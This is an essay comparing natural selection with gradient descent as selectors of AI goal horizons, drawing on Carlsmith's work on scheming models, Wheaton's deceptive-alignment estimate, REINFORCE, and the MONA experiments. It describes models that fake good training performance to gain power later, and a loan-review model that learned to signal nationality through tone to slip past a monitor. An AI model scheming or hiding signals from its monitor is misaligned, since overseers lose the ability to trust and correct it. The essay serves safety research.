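# Evolution versus gradient descent as selectors of goal horizons

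## The argument from human horizons to trained models

Natural selection produced humans, and gradient descent produces the neural networks behind current AI systems. Both processes score things by their results and keep more of what scored well, and the products of both can pursue goals that nobody wrote into them. AI safety researchers therefore sometimes treat human evolution as a precedent for AI training. One argument from this precedent starts with the fact that some humans care about what will happen millions of years from now, although nothing that far off ever affected which of their ancestors survived. If evolution could produce such minds, an AI system that its developers score only on short tasks might also come to care about the distant future.

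A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, often many billions of them. Gradient descent is the usual way to set them. Developers run the network on a batch of examples, compute a number called the loss that measures how badly it did, and use calculus to find how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. They then shift every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat. If θ stands for the parameters, L(θ) for the loss and η for a small step size, each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) lists the slope of the loss for each parameter.

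In reinforcement learning, a model acts in an environment, such as a game or a conversation, and receives a reward that depends on the outcome. Training then adjusts the model's policy, its mapping from situations to actions, so that better-rewarded actions become more probable. An episode is the stretch of activity after which the training process scores the model, and a reset usually follows. One game of chess or one exchange with a user might be an episode.

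*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* divides natural selection, which computes no gradients, into four stages. First, a new generation is born. Second, its members learn throughout their lives, over many billions of steps in total. Third, they die, and what they learned is lost. Fourth, the species' mix of inherited traits shifts slightly because some members left more offspring than others.

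An agent's goal horizon is how far into the future it cares about the consequences of its actions, as distinct from how far ahead it can plan. A parent who takes a toddler for a vaccination plans only an afternoon but cares about the child's health over the next eighty years. A wedding caterer may spend a year planning one evening and have no interest in anything after it.

A bounded goal gives no weight to consequences after some point in time. An unbounded goal has no such cut-off, though later consequences may count for less. A goal can be bounded without referring to time. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith (2023) gives the example of a model that cares whether its answer to a user is honest but is indifferent to what the answer goes on to cause.

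The difference matters because an advanced AI might be what Carlsmith calls a "schemer", a model that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. He put the probability of this at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than human, aware of its own situation, and trained with the standard methods of the time on varied, long, real-world tasks. In the same year, David Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* put the chance of a closely related outcome below 1 per cent. Both writers treat a beyond-episode goal as a requirement, meaning a goal that concerns consequences after the incentivized episode. That is Carlsmith's term for the period after an action in which its consequences can causally affect the training updates. A model that cares about nothing after that period has no reason to seek power for later.

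### The premises

Carlsmith introduces the human precedent alongside an invented example. Developers train a model to collect as many gold coins as it can in ten minutes. The model might learn to want coins within the ten minutes, but it might instead learn to want as many coins as possible over all time. The open-ended goal could score just as well, or it could score somewhat worse and survive because training is not strict enough to remove it. Something like this, he suggests, appears to have happened with humans. His instance is longtermists, people who give great moral weight to the very distant future and try to act accordingly. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

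1. Evolution has never selected creatures on the consequences of their actions a trillion years later.
2. Some humans aim at such consequences anyway.
3. Training on bounded episodes resembles evolution in the respect that matters here.
4. So training on bounded episodes can produce unbounded goals.

Premise 1 is close to arithmetic, since evolution has been running for a few billion years and a trillion years is hundreds of times longer. It shows that the most distant futures humans care about lie beyond any period over which selection has acted, but it leaves open over how long a period selection responds to an organism's behavior. That period might be a lifetime, a few generations or much more. The longer it is, the smaller the gap between it and an unbounded goal, and the less the human case resembles a ten-minute coin hunt.

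Premise 2 seems safe if it means only that the distant future makes some difference to what some people do. Concern for the year one trillion can determine which problems a longtermist works on, even though interest in those problems and a desire for colleagues' good opinion probably always help motivate the daily work.

On Carlsmith's account, evolution left humans with a tangle of local habits, desires and impulses rather than well-defined, coherent goals. Some people reflected on these and concluded that what they really wanted, or what was truly good, required acting on very long timescales. He sketches a parallel for AI. Training a model to get gold coins might at first give it only a loose set of inclinations in favour of coins, which would be good enough for most of training. Later, the model might start to put its inclinations in order and settle on pursuing coins over all time. Neither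 evolution nor training has to favour long horizons as such for these goals to arise.

The argument depends most on the remaining premise, premise 3. Carlsmith states it conditionally, saying that the human case is relevant to the extent that evolution is an analogy for machine learning. The essay that supplied the four stages of selection rejects a related analogy, between how evolution produced human capabilities and how training produces AI capabilities, and it stresses that each generation's learning is lost at death. An analogy could fail for capabilities and hold for goal horizons, or the reverse, so premise 3 needs to be examined separately.

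### What one case can support

The word "can" in step 4 makes its conclusion an existence claim, meaning that bounded scoring does not rule out unbounded goals. People who worry about scheming usually also want a frequency claim, that training on bounded episodes will produce such goals often, or at least not rarely. The human case is much stronger evidence for the existence claim than for the frequency claim.

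If premise 3 holds, a single case is enough to establish the existence claim. Anyone who believes that a process with a limited time window can never produce a goal with an unlimited horizon has to explain why longtermists are not a counterexample.

For the frequency claim, suppose one person thinks that processes of this kind produce unbounded goals 5 per cent of the time and another thinks 50 per cent. If someone had picked humanity at random from a large pool of comparable processes, finding longtermists would favour the higher figure by ten to one. But people cite humans because humans have the trait, and an example chosen for that reason is weaker evidence about rates. If the search was wide enough to succeed at either rate, the example is no evidence at all. The search here was narrow, since humans are the only evolved species that plainly thinks about such timescales. The human case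 may therefore favour the higher rates somewhat, but it does not show by how much.

It is also unclear whether to count species or individuals. The rate is one out of one if we count species, but among individuals it depends on how an unbounded goal is defined. Longtermists are a small minority. However, a woman who wants her descendants to do well, with no date after which she would stop caring, also has an unbounded goal, even if she rarely thinks past her grandchildren. The share of people with unbounded goals could therefore be tiny or include most people. Nobody has settled whether a trained model corresponds to a species or to a person.

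Carlsmith makes the same distinction between the two claims. He thinks the human example is useful for illustrating a possible dynamic, but he is sceptical of anchoring on it as evidence of what to expect from AI systems. He points out that some humans show little inclination to reflect on their goals in this systematic way, yet perform other human-level cognitive tasks well. Harder tasks may not require such reflection either. Even a model that did reflect might not arrive at a beyond-episode goal, especially if most of its initial impulses had targets within the episode. Reflective humans often choose to focus on the short term. Carlsmith also worries that longtermists, who are common in his own field of AI alignment, may assume too readily that any rational mind would come to share their view.

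Carlsmith relies mainly on features of training and of goals in general to assess whether beyond-episode goals are the default. In favour of this, he observes that goals do not normally come with time limits. A model given five minutes to solve a mathematics problem may still care in the sixth minute whether the problem gets solved, and making it indifferent would take extra work. Against this, the updates do not directly push the model towards such a goal, and they push against it whenever it reduces reward. For example, a model would score badly if it spent its five minutes writing an appeal for somebody to solve the problem within the next century. Both points describe mechanisms, and any claim about how often such goals arise needs some mechanism to support it.

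### The exchange under Wheaton's essay

In 2023 a commenter also used the human precedent to object to an argument by Wheaton. Wheaton had argued that gradient descent has no way of systematically favouring long-term goals, because it proceeds by small steps that each improve performance on the current batch. He thought developers would probably need training data that span years or decades to give a model goals that span years or decades. The commenter replied that this reasoning seemed to show that effective altruists were impossible. Effective altruism is a movement devoted to finding the best ways of doing good, and many longtermists belong to it. The commenter said that some effective altruists have goals that extend billions of years, although evolution shaped them by much more local results, such as the fate of their genes over the next one to three generations.

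The objection is strong because it needs only the existence claim. For the same reason, it can't do much to undermine an estimate of 1 per cent, since a rare outcome is still possible. It counts more against the suggestion about training data, because humans seem to be a straightforward exception to the rule that a long-term goal needs an equally long period of training.

One of Wheaton's two replies was that evolution's window is not short. He argued that the effects of genes carry on indefinitely, so evolution is more like a process that rewards a model for its long-term effects, and he had no doubt that deliberate training of that sort could produce long-term goals. This does not refute premise 1, because no gene has yet spread or vanished because of anything a trillion years off. It does challenge the commenter's "generation or three", but how strongly depends on how selection works through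 descendants.

His other reply was that evolution is a poor analogy for gradient descent, though he said first that he knew much less about evolution than about machine learning. He compared gradient descent to climbing a hill by local steps, and evolution to many points scattered over the hill, which spawn new points at random and die with odds that depend on their position. He called evolution far more chaotic and noted that it does not require each improvement to be tiny. He added that culture evolves alongside genes and complicates how people form values, and that a social species gains from members who can adjust their values to fit in. He asked why gradient descent would favour a capacity for sudden conversions to longtermism.

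The differences are real, but it is not obvious which of them affect horizons. Randomness might let through an unbounded goal, but it might equally let through an odd bounded one. Culture is more likely to matter, since many longtermists first met longtermism in a book or an argument, but language models learn from text that contains the same books and arguments. The commenter did not raise these points and later apologised for not answering the reply.

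In a separate thread, the same commenter had compared training to learning within a single human brain. Wheaton objected that evolution and individual learning are extremely different processes, and asked how both could be relevant analogies. He thought both were poor. Premise 3 is ambiguous on this point, because both processes shape a human's goals and the premise does not specify which one training resembles. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum offered a version based only on individual learning. People who care nothing for outcomes a hundred or a thousand years away sometimes get "sold on longtermism" and suddenly care about outcomes ten thousand years away, and the reader suggested that a model's horizon might jump too. Wheaton, who posts there as DavidW, answered that human value learning was again a poor analogy, and that a jump under gradient descent would have to begin with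 a tiny change that was already beneficial.

Most differences between evolution and gradient descent have no bearing on goal horizons. A difference matters only if someone can describe a mechanism by which it makes bounded goals more or less likely in a trained model than in an evolved human. A difference that weakens the analogy could still make trained models *more* likely than humans to have unbounded goals, as it would if selection had given humans an inborn impatience that training does not instil. A modest shift in the odds is enough to change the frequency claim, but the existence claim fails only if a difference rules out, for trained models, every way that humans came to care about the distant future.

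## Which consequences affect a gradient update

It is unclear how long natural selection continues to respond to an organism's actions. For a trained model, the equivalent question has an exact answer, because the update rule determines which consequences of an action can change the parameters. The basic update rule in reinforcement learning is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992.

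### The REINFORCE update

Suppose an episode has n steps. At step t the agent is in situation sₜ, chooses action aₜ with probability π(aₜ | sₜ), and receives reward rₜ. Training adjusts the parameters θ, which determine those probabilities, to raise J(θ), the average total reward per episode.

The reward for a given course of events is fixed, so changing θ affects the average reward only by changing how likely each course of events is. If p is the probability of one course of events up to step t, then the average reward at that step is the sum of p × rₜ over all possible courses, and its slope is the sum of ∇p × rₜ. Because ∇p = p × ∇log p, the slope is also the average of rₜ × ∇log p, which developers can estimate by running the agent and recording what happens. Since p is a product of the probabilities of the agent's choices and the environment's responses, log p is a sum with a separate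 term for each. The environment's terms do not depend on θ, so they drop out of ∇log p.

Each reward thus gives credit to every action the agent took up to that point. Siboni (2026), in *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations*, follows this route and then collects the terms by action instead of by reward, which gives the standard formula:

∇J(θ) = average of Σₜ Gₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ), where Gₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ

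Gₜ is the reward-to-go, the reward from step t to the end of the episode. After running an episode, developers replace θ with θ + η Σₜ Gₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ). The sign is plus because developers want to increase reward, whereas they want to decrease loss. The update reinforces each action in proportion to the reward that followed it before the episode ended.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version in which each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. Rewards late in the episode therefore count for less, but the sum stops at step n whatever the value of γ. Developers also commonly subtract a reference value, called a baseline, from Gₜ, so that actions that earn less than the baseline become less probable.

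Gₜ also omits rewards from before step t, because an action cannot change the past. Siboni proves that the terms for those rewards would average out to zero if they were included. Rewards after step n are omitted only because the training process stops counting there, even though an action can still affect them. For example, a robot might start a fire in the last second of an episode, and the update would ignore the fire even if it burned for a week.

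### Two agents that want coins

Consider two agents in a coin-collecting game. One wants coins in this episode and the other wants coins ever. In most episodes the same actions serve both goals, since each agent does best by picking up every coin it can reach. Both then earn the same rewards at the same steps, and their updates reinforce the same actions by the same amounts. (Networks with different goals have different parameters, so the detailed adjustments differ, but no term in the formula favours one goal over the other.)

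Suppose that one episode in ten offers a choice between one coin now and three coins after the episode ends. The first agent takes the one coin. The second waits for the three, so its reward-to-go for that choice is zero. It earns 0.1 coin less per episode on average than the first agent, and training makes it more likely to take the immediate coin. The difference would be the same if three million coins were waiting, because the update depends only on coins collected before the episode ends.

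The correction may be slow. Let q be the probability that the agent takes the immediate coin, and suppose a single parameter x controls this choice, with q = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The average push on x per episode is 0.1 × q(1 − q), which is 0.025 when the agent takes the immediate coin half the time but only about 0.001 when it does so one time in a hundred. REINFORCE works with actions the agent tries, so it can rarely reinforce taking the immediate coin if the agent nearly always waits. The average push also shrinks in proportion if the choice comes up less often.

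The correction's effect on the agent's goal is also uncertain. The update makes one action more probable in one kind of situation. It might shorten the agent's goal horizon, or add a habit of taking any coin on offer without changing the goal. A model that understands its training could even take the coin for the sake of later coins, if it expects that scoring well now will help it get them. Carlsmith therefore says that training penalises such goals when they sacrifice reward before a model has that understanding. Developers can add more of these choices on purpose, as in adversarial training.

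An unbounded goal might also earn extra reward within the episode. Carlsmith suggests that "maximize gold coins over all time" could be simpler for a network to represent than the version with a ten-minute limit, which might leave more of its capacity for finding coins. Training would then favour the unbounded goal, even though coins collected after the ten minutes never affected an update.

So the end of the episode removes one source of pressure towards an unbounded goal, and training penalises such a goal only when it reduces reward. The lack of that pressure fits Wheaton's claim that gradient descent does not systematically favour long-term goals, but supporting his estimate of below 1 per cent also requires a reason why such goals would rarely arise in other ways. How often they survive depends partly on how many training tasks contain a real trade-off between now and later.

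### Where an episode ends

All this assumes we know where the reward-to-go stops. Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of episode that people tend to conflate. The incentivized episode depends on cause and effect, while the intuitive episode is whatever natural-seeming unit the developers decided to call an episode.

The length of the training run sets an upper limit on the length of the incentivized episode. If training began on 1 January 2023 and finished on 1 July, no update could have depended on what an action caused more than six months later. For an action on 1 June, the limit was one month. The incentivized episode could be far shorter, because updates may depend only on what happens within each conversation.

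The period that developers call an episode can differ from the period over which consequences affect the gradient update. Carlsmith imagines an agent that each day, which the developers call an episode, can either take 1 unit of reward for itself or give 10 units to the next day's agent. If the reward-to-go stops at the end of the day, taking always earns one unit more than giving, whether the agent received a gift from the day before (11 versus 10) or not (1 versus 0). Simple policy-gradient agents do learn to take. If the developers instead added up rewards over two days, today's gift would count in today's update and giving would earn more. Some other training methods, including outer loops that select among whole agents, can also favour giving while the developers still call each day an episode. Carlsmith therefore recommends checking the details of a training process, and running experiments,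 before concluding that it gives a model no incentive to pursue consequences after the episode.

Even month-long episodes put no direct pressure on a model to care about distant galaxies in the year five trillion. Carlsmith still thinks longer episodes make goals that extend beyond the episode somewhat more likely, because the model gets more practice reasoning about distant consequences and knows more about them. He presents this as an intuition, and it seems plausible to me only as a modest effect.

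### Why next-token training looks further than the next token

Developers first train language models to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of existing text. This training can reward a model for preparing further ahead than the next token, so a single token is the wrong unit to treat as an episode, even though each prediction has its own loss.

A language model's errors on later tokens can change how it processes earlier ones. Most language models are transformers, which compute a set of internal numbers at each position in the text. A mechanism called attention lets later positions use the numbers from earlier ones. If the model predicts the fiftieth token badly, gradient descent traces the error back through attention and also adjusts the computation at the tenth. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* gives the example of a model that retrieves the Eiffel Tower's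 location as soon as it processes "The Eiffel Tower", even though the next word is almost certainly "is" and the location matters only later.

Another possible explanation for such cases is that whatever helps with the next token often happens to help with later ones too. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, separated the two explanations by training models with the gradients to earlier positions blocked. On an artificial task, they found clear evidence of "pre-caching", which is computation that is useless for the current prediction but helps with later ones. On ordinary language, the results were more consistent with coincidental overlap, though pre-caching increased with model size.

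In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) used the same blocking technique on a small puzzle. The model reads a run of random tokens and must then produce the ones that most often followed the token "A". During the random run, noticing that the previous token was "A" does not help the model predict the next token, but it needs that information later. Blocking the gradients between positions prevented small transformers from learning the task. Rofin and colleagues also studied a model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, and they attributed some of its knowledge of squares irrelevant to the next move to pre-caching. How far ahead models prepare seems to depend on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), the link between a model's early computation and its later outputs faded quickly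 on a grammar task but held steady or grew on another.

None of this trains a model to influence what comes later, because the training text is already written and the model's predictions can't change it. Suppose that in the training data an easy word always follows "heads" and a hard one always follows "tails". Predicting "heads" too often would not improve the model's later predictions, because it would not change how often "tails" appears. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls this consequence-blindness, and notes that it partly breaks down when developers train on text that models have written. Next-token training therefore pushes a model to prepare for later predictions, which is closer to planning than to having a long goal horizon. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model's own actions help determine what happens next.

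### Rewarding predicted consequences

An update can also depend on a forecast. Suppose a model acts on Monday, its action yields coins on Friday, and the developers update it on Saturday according to how many coins it got. Now suppose instead that an expert predicts Friday's coins on Tuesday, and the developers use the prediction to update the model on Wednesday. If the prediction is perfect, the two updates are the same, even though the coins do not exist yet on Wednesday. Carlsmith counts only actual consequences when he measures the incentivized episode, so the episode includes Friday in the first case but not in the second. He points out that forecasts are one way to train a model towards long-term goals within short episodes.

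A company that wants a model to maximise its profit over the next year cannot wait a year for every reward, but it can reward the model today for decisions that an evaluator expects to be profitable. The evaluator's forecasts then limit how far ahead the model learns to look, and the length of the episode hardly matters.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested this general kind of training at Google DeepMind in *MONA*. Their method sets γ to zero, so that only the reward for an action itself can reinforce it. That reward combines an immediate reward with an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can think any distance ahead but must not look at what the action led to.

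An experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows why that restriction matters. A language model rewrote invented loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in that text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the decision also reinforced the rewriting, and the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. It summarised a Welsh applicant's finances kindly and an otherwise identical English applicant's with suspicion. Under MONA, the model sent no such signals and did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

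The researchers then had a frozen model make the loan decision and used the result as the approval score for the rewriting. The hidden signals reappeared, even though each update still covered a single step. In Carlsmith's terms, the incentivized episode for the rewriting now included the loan decision, because that decision was an actual consequence of the rewriting and affected the update.

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to stop models from learning harmful strategies that their overseers don't understand. The experiments measured what models did rather than what they cared about, and a model might choose far-sighted actions only because they win approval today. The researchers argue that MONA removes the incentive to set up rewards for later steps, but they allow that a model could still get such aims from other parts of its training.

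Carlsmith describes how approval could produce a real concern for the long term. He compares the model to an employee whose supervisor is very good at judging which work will bring long-term profit and very hard to fool. An employee who simply cares about long-term profit may get reviews at least as good as those of one who studies the supervisor, because he spends no effort on second-guessing. Forecasts also reveal less than results. An evaluator may see that a plan will make the company successful in three years but miss the harm it will do to others, so training could instil a different long-term goal from the intended one. Training on approval can therefore actively favour goals that extend beyond short episodes, though nobody has shown how often it leads a model to adopt such a goal instead of merely seeking approval.

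### An objection to the definition

A commenter on the Alignment Forum argued that Carlsmith's idea of an incentivized episode is confused. Carlsmith had said that, by definition, training does not directly pressure a model to care about anything after the episode. The commenter replied that a definition can settle which events cause the updates but not which goals the updates favour.

The commenter described a developer who rewards whatever behaviour best indicates concern about events after some date. With good enough tools for inspecting a network's internals, the developer could reward the concern itself. Every cause of the updates would lie inside the episode, yet the training would directly target a beyond-episode goal. The commenter compared this to keeping a number x small, which also keeps x² small, whichever of the two someone adjusts directly. They suggested the name "incentivizing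 episode" because the period creates the incentives but may encourage more than caring about that period.

The objection is right about what the definition implies. Gₜ contains only rewards from within the episode, but those rewards can still be higher for models that care about later events. Carlsmith had already granted much of this, writing that when a longer-term goal earns more reward, it is more natural to say that training directly pressures the model towards it. He still called such goals beyond-episode because the consequences they concern come too late to affect the gradients. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as direct pressure.

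The causal definition remains useful because actual consequences can correct mistakes that forecasts cannot. If an evaluator approves a plan that turns out badly three years later, after training has ended, no update will reflect the bad result. Actual outcomes would therefore not correct a model that had learned to value the wrong thing about the distant future.

The commenter expected pressure towards beyond-episode goals to be common, but was less sure how often it would favour them over goals confined to the episode. This probably varies a lot between kinds of training. A goal about next year would do little to increase the reward of a chess program that is rewarded only for winning, but it might considerably increase the reward of a model whose evaluators score its business plans for their long-term promise.

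## Evolution shapes reward systems, and learning shapes goals

REINFORCE updates the same parameters that chose the action. Natural selection affects an animal's choices only indirectly, by changing how common different genes are in a population. Genes guide the growth of the brain, including the reward system, the inborn circuitry that produces the signals an animal learns from. The animal then learns throughout its life, and its goals come from that learning.

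A child may want to go to the bakery on the corner, though no gene refers to the bakery. Genes made sugar taste good, and the child learned to want to go there after trying a bun. If the buns turned out to be harmful, selection could respond only over generations, by altering what tastes good or how children learn from taste. A gradient update, by contrast, would directly and immediately make a model less likely to visit the bakery if visiting earned it less reward.

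Evolution therefore involves an inner loop, in which each animal learns, and an outer loop, which sorts animals by how their lives turned out. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, simulated both loops with small neural networks. Each network started with inherited parameters, learned by gradient descent, and was more likely to have offspring if it did well after training. The offspring inherited the parent's starting parameters with random changes, but nothing the parent had learned.

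After 2,000 generations on a pole-balancing task, the evolved networks had no skill at birth, keeping the pole up for about 5 steps, compared with 7 for untrained networks and 1,000 for networks trained in the ordinary way. On another task, which involved learning the attributes of various items, 4,000 generations of selection cut the training a network needed from 1,597 passes through the data to 148. The journal's editors called the evidence incomplete, and it comes from only two small tasks. Still, the result shows how selection can change how readily an animal learns a behaviour without forming the behaviour itself.

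### The best reward for a learner

If selection works on reward systems, it should favour rewards that lead learners to reproduce. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, stated this as an optimisation problem. An agent A spends its life in an environment E, which comes from some distribution P of possible environments. The agent learns from a reward function r, and its life produces a history h. A fitness function F then scores the whole history, for example by counting offspring. The optimal reward function is

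r* = the r that maximises the average of F(h), where E varies according to P and h is the life of agent A learning from r in E.

The agent tries to maximize its reward, r, and never sees its fitness, F. An obvious candidate for r is fitness itself, say one unit of reward per child. The search includes that candidate, so the best reward can never do worse than it. The best reward can do better if the agent is limited, perhaps because its life is short or it cannot see everything that matters.

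In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) introduced the framework with a simple case. Their agent gained fitness only by eating, but it could not eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best purely fitness-based reward included a penalty for thirst. The penalty had to be small, because agents penalized heavily for thirst drank so often that they ate too little.

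The 2010 article reports two experiments. One simulated a bird that lived for 10,000 steps on a grid of nine squares, laid out as three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and the bird could see it only from the same square. When the bird ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness was the number of worms the bird ate. The reward was a weighted sum of a bonus for eating and a bonus for novelty. The novelty bonus was 1 − 1/c, where c was the number of steps since the bird had last taken the same action in the same situation.

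| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Average worms per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for eating worms nearly starved. Its model of the world could not track which corridors it had already checked, so it got stuck expecting food where it had once found some. Adding a novelty bonus kept it moving from corridor to corridor. The best reward combined this bonus with one for eating, since otherwise the bird would have walked over worms instead of eating them.

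The other experiment used a larger grid with two boxes in randomly chosen corners. A closed box held food, but the agent had only one step after opening it to eat before the food escaped. An open box closed again with probability 0.1 at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions under two conditions. In one, agents lived for 10,000 steps and food was always available. In the other, they lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half.

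In both conditions, the best reward function gave a hungry agent more for opening a box than for being hungry otherwise, although opening a box adds nothing to fitness. Agents with the longer life had no food early on and spent that time playing with boxes, so they already knew how to get food when it appeared. A hungry agent earned 0.1 or 0.2 for opening a box in the shorter life, but −0.01 in the longer one, which was attractive only because ordinary hunger earned −0.05. The conditions also differed in when food appeared, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of lifespan.

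### A longer life changes the best reward

In *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) varied only the length of an agent's life and found that the best reward function depended on it. The agent lived on a six-by-six grid with an endless supply of worms in one corner and fish in another. A worm was worth 0.04 and a fish 1. To catch a fish, the agent had to pick up a worm, carry it past some barriers without eating it, and use it as bait. Sorg tried lives of 1,000 to 50,000 steps, in increments of 1,000, and searched for the best reward function at each length.

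The best reward function produced agents that ate worms in lives of up to 25,000 steps and agents that fished in lives of 26,000 steps or more. Sorg compared the reward functions on either side of this switch. With the first, the agent soon settled next to the worms and gained a steady 0.04 per step. With the second, it took about 12,000 steps to learn to fish and then gained faster. In a life of about 25,500 steps, that leaves only a little over half the time for fishing, so the agent has to gain nearly twice as much per step while fishing to match the total from eating worms. Lives longer than that favour fishing.

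The agent could not see a clock and had no information about how long it would live, so the length of its life could affect what it pursued only through the reward function that the search had picked. This is a clear case of an outer loop shaping what a learner pursues through its rewards.

A longer period of selection did not, however, produce a longer goal horizon. The discount factor γ was 0.99 in the main experiment at every length of life, so a reward 100 steps away had 37 per cent of its full weight, and a reward 1,000 steps away had about 0.004 per cent. An agent suited to a life of 50,000 steps looked no further ahead than an agent suited to 1,000. The two had different rewards, and the fishing reward happened to lead a short-sighted learner to a strategy that worked well over a long life.

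Sorg's agents also had unbounded goals in the strict sense, because a discount factor of 0.99 never reduces the weight of a future reward to zero. The outer loop scored only what happened during an agent's life, but the learner's objective extended past the end of it. This looks like a small-scale version of the human precedent, but it is weak evidence for that precedent. Sorg chose the discounting formula before the search began, whereas evolution could also have changed how steeply animals discount.

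Well-chosen rewards can make up for limited planning. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) returned to the bird and its corridors, but let the bird see the worm from anywhere and limited how many steps ahead it could plan. Reaching the worm from the worst starting point required looking eight steps ahead. Birds that planned fewer steps ahead did better with a novelty bonus, which at some planning depths helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning. At eight steps, a reward only for eating worked as well as any other. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) applies a similar idea to engineering, altering the reward so that an algorithm with a short horizon maximises the original total reward over a long one.

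Selection could therefore respond to results over a whole lifetime without producing animals that care about a whole lifetime, because it was enough to give short-sighted animals the right things to enjoy. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argued that a creature with a complete understanding of cause and effect would do best by maximising its expected number of descendants, but that valuing food and sex works better for creatures without that understanding.

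This makes it less likely that human concern for the distant future is itself an adaptation, and more likely that it grew out of learning. It also means that the period over which selection acts is a poor guide to human goal horizons. Wheaton therefore cannot explain why longtermists exist merely by pointing out that the effects of genes continue indefinitely. He would need to show how those effects changed what people learn to care about.

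### What a genome can specify

A genome has to influence the brain before the brain has learned anything. An essay in Asterisk describes Steve Byrnes's theory of how this might work. Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts with almost no knowledge and builds a model of the world. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed by the genes and sends the signals that train the learning subsystem. Rewards for survival or reproduction alone would come too late to teach a young animal anything, so the steering subsystem rewards things like warmth, food, play and company.

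But people also respond strongly to things their genes could not have anticipated. One example from the essay is feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of an admired scientist. The steering subsystem has no concept of a scientist. That concept forms during life, and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent it. Byrnes proposes that the brain contains hundreds or thousands of "Thought Assessors", circuits that learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. If thoughts of a certain kind tend to come just before an inborn reaction, such as flinching or laughing, a Thought Assessor learns the link, and later the thought alone can set off the reaction. Experiments are consistent with parts of this theory. For instance, researchers have found circuits for laughter by tickling rats. But according to the essay, the details of the theory are far from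 validated.

A genome seems unable to refer to a time limit on a goal. "Care about nothing after next spring" and "care about nothing after your death" both depend on ideas that a child takes years to learn. If the genome cannot locate those ideas, it can't use them to limit what a person cares about. Evolution may therefore have had no easy way to give people time-limited goals, even if such goals would have helped them reproduce.

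The genome can't specify a date, but it can set general properties of learning, such as how quickly a reward's value falls with delay. This affects every goal and requires no concept of the future, though it makes distant things matter less rather than imposing a cut-off. Thought Assessors, the circuits that learn to predict inborn reactions from thoughts, suggest another, more speculative way a genome could affect goal horizons without referring to them. If thoughts about remote events rarely come before any inborn reaction, these circuits will learn to predict no reaction, and most people will feel little about the distant future.

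The genome is equally unable to encode an unbounded goal. Its limits can therefore explain why human goals might lack time limits only if learned goals lack them by default. They do if Carlsmith is right that goals do not normally come with time limits. If he is wrong, and learned goals tend to stay close to the situations that formed them, then the genome's limits would also have kept evolution from extending those goals.

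Gradient descent doesn't refer to concepts either, but it can weaken a goal that reduces the model's reward, as with the agent that waited for later coins, without anyone having to find the goal first. Natural selection also acts on the effects of behaviour, since people who have fewer children because they care about the distant future leave fewer copies of their genes. But selection can act on this concern only if an inherited difference made it more likely, and the next generation has to learn its goals from scratch. Gradient descent changes the network that has the goal and then tests it on the next batch, so it acts more directly on the goal behind an action that lowers reward.

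Developers of language models have a further advantage over evolution. When reinforcement learning begins, the model has already been trained on a great deal of text and probably has concepts such as "after this task is finished". A grader who reads the model's plans can mark down any that aim at effects after the task ends, which no genome has ever been able to do. This makes bounded goals easier to instil on purpose, although the model might learn to leave its longer aims out of its plans. Developers can also instil unbounded goals more easily, as when a company rewards decisions expected to bring profit years later.

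### The case against the comparison with evolution

The best-known argument that evolution is the wrong comparison for AI training rests on these two loops. Quintin Pope made it in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Pope describes the same structure in four stages: birth, learning, death and a shift in inherited traits. The "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when an AI's abilities suddenly jump and methods for keeping it safe stop working. People who expect one often point out that human abilities grew very rapidly in a period too short for much genetic change.

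Pope estimates that a brain makes at least two learning updates per second. Over a generation of twenty years, that comes to about 1.2 billion updates for each person, while evolution takes a single step. According to Pope, human abilities began to grow rapidly when culture let people pass on part of their learning before they died. AI developers can't make a similar gain by preserving learning that would otherwise be lost, because they put most of their computation into training one large model and keep the result.

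Pope argues that to repeat what happened to humans for the same reasons, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective did not include human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer loop, and never step in while it learned. Natural selection likewise does not step in when a child starts to learn something that will reduce its fitness. AI researchers have tried training with two loops, but with far smaller ratios of inner to outer optimisation. In one well-known method, the inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer loop, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner loop.

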